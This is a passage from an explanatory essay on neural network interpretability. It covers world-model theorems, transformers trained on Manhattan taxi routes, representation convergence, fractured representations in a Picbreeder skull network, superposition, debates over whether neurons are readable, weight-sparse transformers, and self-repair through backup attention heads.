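Making goals a hundred times longer makes the largest possible error about ten times smaller. Even a poor agent must encode an accurate model if its goals are long enough. An agent with only 1 per cent of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.99) has the same limit on its error with 1,000 attempts as a perfect agent has with ten.

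The guarantee is weak for rare events. If pressing turned the lamp on once in a thousand times, a perfect agent would always bet that ten presses would all fail, so the researcher would estimate the chance as zero. An agent can therefore be competent while containing no information about unlikely outcomes, including dangerous ones.

The guarantee does not hold for agents that care only about the next state. Suppose pressing and waiting were equally likely to turn the lamp on. Both actions would then be optimal, whether the shared chance was 20 or 90 per cent, so one could not infer that chance from the agent's choice. Richens and colleagues prove that the same is true of one-step goals in general. The retinal network gives one answer and takes no further action, so this theorem gives no reason to expect it to contain a model of the eye.

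#### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure, which asks agents to bet on runs of successes or runs of failures, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 200, the average error was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them.

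The experiment is weaker evidence for the wider claim, because the researchers designed the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The procedure had no access to that model, but the researchers already knew it existed. A better test would use agents not designed to have such a model.

The theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant about its environment and never acts at random, which excludes most practical systems. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment and may act at random.

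### Causal models

A world model of this kind can leave out what causes what. Suppose that whenever the lamp is on, the room is warm. An agent can plan well by knowing that light and warmth go together and how its actions affect both. It doesn't need to know whether the lamp heats the room or warmth triggers the lamp. But if someone replaced the bulb with one that gives off no heat, an agent that believed warmth triggers the lamp would make mistakes.

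In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt conclude that any agent that can solve a decision task robustly when conditions shift must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. Richens and colleagues later compared this theorem with the one about new goals, and found that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one.

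In both theorems, therefore, what an agent must know depends on the range of its competence. The coherence scores discussed earlier don't measure this range, since a system that does only one thing can still score highly.

### The taxi routes

Performing a single task well may require little knowledge of the environment. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride listed the starting intersection, the destination and a series of directions, such as north or south-west. The models learned to predict the next direction without seeing the map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

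One model learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers had randomly altered the distances, and a third from 91 million random walks. All three seemed to have learned the city's layout. At least 96 per cent of their routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. Nearly all of their predicted turns were legal, and probes could identify the current intersection from their activations at least 91 per cent of the time.

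Legal turns are weaker evidence than they appear. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will predict a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

The researchers therefore used two tests that look further ahead. In the compression test, they compared two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. A model should accept the same continuations after both, because the same ones are legal. In the distinction test, they used routes that end in different situations and checked whether the model accepted each continuation only after the route where it was legal. The researchers also forced the models to take random detours by replacing some of their chosen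 turns with other legal ones.

| Training rides | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

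A model with a correct map would score 1 on both tests and complete every route. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors couldn't explain the distortion.

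The two models trained on shortest routes don't contradict Richens and colleagues. Getting back on course from anywhere in the city is the kind of varied competence that would require a map, and these models lacked that competence. The random-walk model is harder to reconcile with their result, because it coped with most detours but still seemed to have a badly distorted map.

#### Inside the random-walk model

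In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's activations and found an accurate map. They calculated a characteristic direction for each intersection by averaging the activations from rides passing through it. With these directions, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections. Probes also correctly predicted the next intersection for 89.2 per cent of legal moves from intersections excluded from the probes' training.

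To check that the model used its information about the taxi's position, the researchers subtracted the direction for the real position and added the direction for another intersection one move from the destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the model usually chose the move that would have been right from the false position. They also found a representation of the direction to the destination. Without it, the model still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant goals.

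The model makes mistakes because it stores 4,516 intersections along overlapping directions, with 90 per cent of the variation in 244 dimensions. When the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the signal for another intersection can be stronger, and the model may output a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. These errors were most likely when the taxi had made at least 60 moves but was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such cases made up 0.1 per cent of ordinary states and 5.4 per cent of states in the test rides.

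Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the activations for both routes identified the correct shared intersection. Strengthening the signal for the true position after each move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of test rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. This is strong evidence for their explanation, although the compression score remained well below 1.

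The models trained on shortest routes do seem to lack a good map. Probes of their activations identified only 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. The earlier probes did better because their scores were averages over positions on rides, which is an easier standard. So a model can produce excellent routes without a good map, or have a good map that looks incoherent when judged by its routes.

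### Whether different networks represent things alike

If capable networks represented the world in similar ways, researchers could reuse what they learned from one network when studying another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. As Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) describe it in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even if one learns from images and another from text.

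Researchers can test this by comparing nearest neighbours. Suppose they give 1,000 photographs to an image network and the captions to a language model. For each photograph, they list the ten others with the most similar activations, then do the same for its caption. If four of the listed photographs correspond to listed captions, that pair scores 0.4. The average over all pairs measures how alike the two networks are. Unrelated networks would score about 10/999, or 0.01.

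Other measures compare the numerical similarities among all the items. Gröger and colleagues show that unrelated networks can score high on these measures, especially if the networks have many units per layer and the researchers test few items. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to have a pair that matches by chance.

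Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the items, so that a photograph of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. They repeated the whole comparison many times on shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and counted only similarity beyond what this produced. Most of the convergence on global measures disappeared. The same items were still close neighbours in different networks, but the distances between them did not match.

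*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion is too narrow. The paper connects all the items in each network using the set of links with the shortest total length, then counts the links that appear in both networks. After the same correction, larger models generally shared more links, even though these links span the whole collection. Agreement weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths. Networks therefore seem to converge on which items belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

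Even if that is right, there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks become aligned but rejects the idea that they converge on reality, partly because the probabilities of events in the world are not themselves a representation.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that measures based on shared variation can't establish what a representation is about. Suppose a network produces the same pattern when shown a fox and when shown a reddish dog at dusk. The pattern might represent foxes and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent anything that is either a fox or a reddish dog at dusk. If two networks shared this pattern exactly, their similarity score would be the same whichever of these it represented.

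Similarity measures can also miss distinctions that a network uses. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) tested three language models on sentences in which a word such as "bank" had different meanings. The word's activations in the two contexts differed most in the middle layers and became more alike in the late layers, where the models' predictions differed most. Swapping the late activations between sentences changed the predictions accordingly. Some of this effect is expected so near the output, but it confirms that the small remaining differences affect the predictions.

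The evidence for shared neighbours modestly supports the uniqueness premise as a tendency among trained networks, but equally accurate models could still use different circuits. The evidence also does little to show that the networks are readable, since two retinal networks could group the same photographs together without anyone knowing why.

### Recoverable and readable

The world-model theorems show that certain information is recoverable, but not that people can read it inside the system. For example, the lamp agent's behaviour on the ten-attempt question could come from a list with one entry for each value of k, with "wait" for 0 to 6 and "press" for 7 to 10. A researcher can work out 0.7 from where the entries change, but the number isn't in the list, and the agent doesn't calculate anything with it.

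*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" has become an ambiguous term, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves only that a model exists in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that the theorem supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

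The recovered model also describes the lamp, not the agent, so it would be the same whether the agent looked up its bets or calculated them. The model is still useful, because someone who knows the lamp's probabilities can predict what a competent agent will do with a new goal.

The researcher also needs a vocabulary, because the procedure can fill in the probabilities only after someone has listed the states and actions and expressed goals in terms of them. Beckmann and colleagues already knew what to look for, since they had the map of Manhattan and could label each activation with the taxi's true position. Their success shows that people can read a representation stored along thousands of overlapping directions when they already know what it should contain. Nobody has a list of the relevant features of the eye, so researchers studying the retinal network have no labels to start with.

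## How training on outputs produces tangled internals

The standard way to train a network is gradient descent. A program runs the network on an example, scores the output, and works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. The score depends only on the output. The theatre network that counts adults and children and the one that holds mixtures of those counts compute the same price for any given group, so they get the same score. A penalty on large weights doesn't favour either network, because rotating the first network's internal values to produce the second's leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged.

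Such a score allows unreadable internals but doesn't make them likely. Allowing them would do no harm if training usually found readable solutions anyway. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) challenges the hope that good internal representations develop on their own as data and computing power grow. Its main evidence is a pair of networks that draw the same picture.

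### Two networks, one skull

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the site made the next generation by altering the small networks that drew the parents. Users had no set target, so someone whose egg began to look like a teapot could pursue the teapot instead. One line of descent led to an image of a skull.

Each of these networks draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network at every position produces the whole image, so the image is a complete record of the network's behaviour at that resolution. Each hidden unit also has an activation at every position, so researchers can plot that unit's activations as an image too.

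Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved skull network into ordinary layers without changing its calculations. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel using gradient descent, and the two skulls look identical.

The pictures of the hidden units look nothing alike in the two networks. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate units show the overall shape of the skull and features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct pictures, because many units pass an earlier one forward. The trained network contains a patchwork of irregular patterns, some with fine detail that resembles no part of a skull. Symmetry is missing from all twelve layers before the output.

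The researchers also swept individual weights, changing one weight gradually and redrawing the image at each step. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight they swept produced a meaningless distortion. The researchers chose the published images to show both networks at their best, but they also released the full set.

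The two programs in the cryptography example behave the same, but a reader can fully understand only one of them, and someone has to design the other to hide its secret. The trained skull network became unreadable through ordinary training on the right outputs, without anyone designing it to hide anything.

### Fracture and entanglement

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces when one would do. It is entangled if parts that should be independent affect one another. The opposite ideal is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each concept and no unwanted interference between them.

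A single row of pixels is enough to show the difference. Let x be the distance to the right of the centre, with negative values to the left, and suppose the row should show two white eyes. Two programs could draw it:

- Unified: ignore the sign of x, then paint the pixel white if the result is between 2 and 4.
- Fractured: paint the pixel white if x is between 2 and 4, or if x is between −4 and −2.

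Both programs paint the same row. To move the eyes apart, a programmer has to change one pair of numbers in the first program but two pairs in the second, where changing only one pair makes the face lopsided. If the second program also used its −4 to mark the edge of the jaw, moving the left eye would distort the jaw, and the program would be entangled as well as fractured.

Both defects make a network harder to explain. Fracture lengthens the explanation, because a reader has to find each piece separately and can't assume that what holds on the left also holds on the right. Entanglement stops the reader from studying the pieces one at a time.

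The evolved skull's history suggests why it avoided these problems. Its ancestors became symmetrical first, then acquired a rough face, and only later turned into a skull, so each new feature built on parts that were already symmetrical. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished image and learned the two halves separately. Kumar and colleagues speculate, reasonably, that something similar happens in language models. These models are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so they may develop a makeshift arithmetic for calculus before they have a general one to reuse.

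Training toward a fixed output may tangle a network's internals more than gradient descent itself does. In a 2011 experiment, Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary method instead of gradient descent, but with finished Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no people choosing along the way. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals, though size is only a hint of fracture.

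### What one image can establish

The most serious technical objection is that the trained network might be orderly when viewed along different axes, as the rotated theatre network is. Kumar and colleagues looked for better axes with a standard statistical method and also moved the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The disorder remained, and it also appeared in networks they trained using the simple units described earlier, which replace negative sums with zero.

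The comparison still favours the evolved network, because the target image was that network's own output and one of the notable finds among thousands of images that users had picked out. Most pictures have no tidy original network to compare with. The researchers analysed two more Picbreeder images in depth and got similar results, but those comparisons favour the evolved networks in the same way.

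Training on a single image also creates almost no pressure to learn symmetry. A network trained to draw a million different skulls might do better to learn symmetry once and reuse it. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility but leave the experiment to others. The skull networks show that trained networks with the same behaviour can differ enormously in readability, but they are much weaker evidence about networks trained on large, varied datasets.

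### Three features in two dimensions

A network can be hard to read even if it represents each concept only once. Suppose it has to keep track of three features of its input, A, B and C, but has only two hidden units. It can store them in superposition, along overlapping directions. The best arrangement spaces them evenly, 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87).

The hidden activations are the sum of the directions for whichever features are present. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by the matching numbers in that feature's direction and adds the results. When only A is present, the reading for B is

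1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5,

which is the cosine of 120 degrees. This unwanted contribution is called interference.

| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

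When one feature is present, the interference is negative, so replacing negative readings with zero removes it. When two are present, each gives a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the network can't distinguish this input from one with no features.

Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together. If A, B and C each appear independently in 1 per cent of inputs, two or more coincide, causing superposition to fail, in about 0.03 per cent. A network that gave A and B a unit each and ignored C would be wrong about C in 1 per cent of inputs, more than thirty times as often. If each feature appeared in half of all inputs, the two designs would fail equally often. Training that scores only outputs will tend to favour superposition when there are many rare features and few units, regardless of how readable the resulting network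 is.

The units are hard to interpret one at a time. Unit 1, for example, is positive for A and negative for both B and C. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Each feature still has one direction, but the researcher doesn't start with a list of the directions.

Packing more features into the same units brings a new kind of error. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two units that hold five concepts, and notes that such a network might mistake "dog" and "heart" together for "apple". If the five concepts' directions are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart, adding two that have a third between them gives the third a reading of 0.62 and each of the two that are actually present only 0.19. The taxi model's illegal turns were mistakes of this general kind.

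Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition is probably a consequence of fractured and entangled circuitry. The three-feature network shows that superposition can arise without fractured circuitry, since a shortage of units is enough to explain the overlap. A tool that separated overlapping features perfectly might still leave a reader with two disconnected mechanisms, one for each side of a skull.

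### Arithmetic by partial rules

The evidence for fracture in language models comes mainly from tasks that have a simple general method, such as addition, which children learn at school. According to Kumar and colleagues, a 2024 study by Nikankin and colleagues found that language models often do arithmetic with a collection of partial rules instead, each of which applies only in certain cases, such as when a number falls within a particular range. In another study, Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule that something near 40 plus something near 50 is near 92.

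A rule this vague is useful only in combination with others. Suppose it narrows the answer to the ten numbers from 88 to 97. A second rule, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, leaves only 95. Together the two rules give the right answer, though neither is a method of addition. With enough such rules, a model could answer every sum on a test without containing the general method.

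Something similar happened with the board game Othello, in which a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by enclosing it between two of their own. Researchers trained a transformer to predict legal moves, and it came to represent the state of the board. But later work found that it updated this representation with many local rules. Kumar and colleagues quote one that applies only when someone has just played on square A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The model then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

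Anyone can understand that rule, but an explanation made of such rules would be too long to satisfy the expressibility premise. A list with one entry for every combination of move, direction and number of captured discs would have 960 entries, whereas the rule book needs one sentence.

Kumar and colleagues also try to detect fracture from behaviour alone. When asked for the total of three pencils, two pens and four erasers, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered nine in all three trials. For three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten each time. Kumar and colleagues call this clear evidence that the model used different procedures for different objects. That claim is too strong, because a single procedure for adding could give the same results if the model sometimes gave it the wrong numbers, for instance because it represented quantities of animals less precisely.

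GPT-4 gets both sums right. It may have learned a general method, or it may have more partial rules that cover more cases, and its answers don't show which. This makes fracture a good example of how a system can be coherent and still hard to interpret. A model with only a few partial rules gives obviously inconsistent answers, which testers find and developers correct, but the best behavioural evidence of fracture disappears once the model has enough rules to answer consistently.

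### The case that neurons are already readable

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. He helped establish the usual view of polysemantic units, which he now disputes, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools.

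Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, a mixture that seemed arbitrary for years. He now thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

The meanings of other neurons drift. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to respond to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation. Someone who saw only the first and last meanings would think them unrelated, but each step makes sense given the one before. Under superposition, by contrast, a network groups things because they rarely occur together, so a researcher can learn almost nothing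 about them from the grouping.

He also offers a different explanation for why InceptionV1's last layer was so hard to read, blaming flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the network has later design improvements but the same size and training data. If this holds up, it is further evidence that a network's readability depends on more than how well it performs.

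#### The figure for Qwen3-32B

The most widely quoted result is Cammarata's set of estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The estimates count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". As quoted in *I Can See Everything*, roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata describes the audits behind these figures as preliminary.

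Many readers compared the 90 per cent with an earlier OpenAI project, in which Cammarata and others could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. *I Can See Everything* warns that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. One difference is that the models are years apart. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* offers a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL itself. Sampling error could shift that figure by about four points either way, and a different definition of "one main meaning" could shift it much more.

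According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. His objection is reasonable, because a researcher who sees enough examples can often invent a theme that covers them. A description should therefore also predict when a neuron will stay inactive. The V-shape account makes such predictions. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

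Counting poles also makes superposition harder to detect. In the three-feature network, unit 2 is positive for B and negative for C, and unit 1 is positive only for A. Three of the network's four poles therefore respond to a single feature each, so it would score 75 per cent with its axes placed as in the table, even though it is built entirely on superposition. The measure is useful for showing how readable each pole is, but a high score doesn't rule out superposition.

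#### Later tests

Some later work tests the claim in ways that depend less on judging what a neuron means. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), concludes that neurons are sparse (only a few matter at any one time), concisely describable and predictable.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, because the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, although the neuron looks like a random mixture if judged only by its inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about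 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, which generally represent related concepts, and that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them.

Research from outside Goodfire and Anthropic also supports this. The usual remedy for superposition has been a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express a model's activations as a longer list of features, few of them active at once. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues compare these features with the model's own neurons and report that the neurons are just as sparse, which weakens the case for needing the second network.

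A larger model can need a larger explanation even if it uses a smaller share of its neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token (a word or part of a word) to predict nearly as well. The test kept the most active neurons, set the others to zero, and allowed prediction error to rise by 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons.

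These studies make it doubtful that most neurons in modern language models are arbitrary mixtures. They provide less evidence about fracture. Every neuron in a model could have a clear meaning while the model still did one thing in hundreds of disconnected ways, as in the Othello model, where every rule is easy to read. Hindustan Times reports another, similar concern from Nanda, that understanding part of what each neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, since neurons may do something quite different in combination.

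The studies do help with one part of the expressibility premise. *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's description of a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. Probably no language has a word for this, but anyone can understand the description. However, language models learn from text that people wrote, so it isn't surprising if people can understand their concepts. A chess network or the retinal network may depend on patterns that nobody has described, and success with language models gives little reason to expect that ordinary words can describe them.

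### Training for readable weights

If networks become tangled because training scores only their outputs, then constraining their internals as well should make them more readable at the same level of performance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a network's weights to be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each unit connects to only a few others, which makes it harder to spread a concept across many units.

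Researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then wrote 20 simple tasks that required the model to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well enough when every unit outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation.

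Sparse models needed circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing just the circuit from a sparse model badly damaged its performance, so the rest of the network could not easily compensate. However, the search removed whole units. A dense model might store a concept neatly along a direction that crosses many units, in which case this method would exaggerate the size of its circuit. The ratio is therefore a better guide to how hard the units are for a person to read than to how complicated the two computations are.

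#### Circuits small enough to check

In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. A unit in the first layer becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head uses the first unit to locate the opening mark, then copies the value of the second unit to the end of the text.
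4. That value determines which closing mark the model writes.

Another task is to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and writes two brackets if the average is high enough. A nested list with two opening brackets in its first 8 tokens has an average of 2/8 = 0.25, compared with 1/8 = 0.125 for a simple list of the same length. If the nested list grows to 32 tokens without new brackets, its average falls to 2/32 = 0.0625, below that of the short simple list, so the model is likely to write one bracket when it needs two.

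Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model makes this mistake on long lists. They could also make it write two brackets after a simple list by putting unmatched brackets in an earlier comment. Long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. Understanding the mechanism let the researchers predict errors on inputs that nobody had tested, which is the advantage that interpretability is supposed to have over a record of good performance.

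The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple, so these are favourable cases. Interpreting each one took about a day. The parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. Those of the bracket circuit have 283, and the parts that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. Someone who did not already have the task in mind would struggle to trace the bracket circuit. In the more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread across several units that also had other functions.

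#### The price

For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, so readability and capability are not strictly opposed. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

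They also tried to use sparse models to interpret dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with bridges that convert each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar change to a signal for whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They present both results as preliminary.

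In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense models it tested.

These experiments support the view that tangled internals result partly from how people train networks, since a different kind of training produced smaller and clearer circuits at the same level of performance. They can't show that every skill has a readable form, even if we accept trade-offs to get one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits, and closing quotation marks is too easy a task to test this.

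## How interchangeable parts keep behaviour stable

Even a network made of tidy parts can be hard to interpret if they can stand in for one another. When one part fails, others make up some of the loss, and the behaviour barely changes. This helps make a system reliable, but it weakens the simplest test of what a part does, which is to remove it and see what changes.

### Removing one part at a time

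Suppose a fire alarm has a smoke sensor and a heat sensor, and rings if either one sends a signal. During a fire, both sensors send one.

| Smoke sensor | Heat sensor | Alarm in a blaze |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | Rings |
| Removed | Working | Rings |
| Working | Removed | Rings |
| Removed | Removed | Silent |

The alarm can't ring without at least one of its two sensors. But an engineer who removes one sensor, puts it back and then removes the other will hear the alarm ring both times, and may wrongly conclude that neither sensor matters.

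The engineer could instead start with both sensors missing and put back one at a time. Either sensor makes the alarm ring, so this test identifies both. But it would fail on a factory press that runs only while a worker holds down two buttons, because one button alone does nothing. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that, for circuits in networks, removal tests can miss parts when any one of them is enough, and restoration tests can miss parts when all of them are necessary. They recommend combining the two kinds of test.

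Automatic tools for finding circuits have the same weakness. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a test of three such tools on a tiny transformer in which either of two attention heads was enough to produce the output. Two of the tools found only one of the heads, and the other found neither.

Removing parts in combination would solve the problem in principle, but there are too many combinations to test. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. If three heads can each do the same job alone, testing every pair would still not reveal that they do it.

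### Self-repair in language models

Self-repair is the tendency of other parts of a network to make up for a part that is removed. The best-known early study is *The Hydra Effect*, by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023). They gave Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They then removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt.

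A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and each layer adds directly to that score or subtracts from it. The researchers compared each layer's direct contribution with how far the score fell when they removed that layer. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the contribution, since removing a layer might also disrupt later ones. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the contribution.

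Two changes explained the difference. In one example, after the researchers removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. The late MLP layers, blocks of ordinary units that alternate with the attention layers, normally lower the leading word's score, but they now lowered it less. For attention layers in the middle of the network, where these effects were strongest, the two changes together recovered about 70 per cent of the loss.

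Researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units and so favours networks that still work when some units are missing. But Chinchilla's developers didn't use dropout, and the model still shows self-repair, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while models from several families processed ordinary text. Self-repair was common but imperfect. It varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes more than made up for the missing head. They attribute a substantial share of it, possibly 30 per cent, to normalisation, a step that divides the activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the division leaves the contributions of the other components slightly larger.

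Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, of which one head contributes 0.5, and removing that head makes everything else 2 per cent larger. The new score is

(15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79.

The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other head or unit has changed its output.

### Finding the backups

In GPT-2 small, three attention heads do much of the computation for completing sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. The model normally scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

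Gong and colleagues prove that a completely idle backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in any test that examines heads one at a time in the intact model. They therefore measure the effect of removing each candidate head, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and look for heads whose removal has a larger effect when the main heads are absent. When one of the eight known backups and one other head are picked at random, this method ranks the backup higher about 94 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact model.

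The method takes little compute, but researchers must already know the main heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

Some circuits may have no strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for distinguishing living from non-living things, then searched the rest of the network again. It found no compact replacement in any of four models, though the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many parts.

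### Repair in larger models

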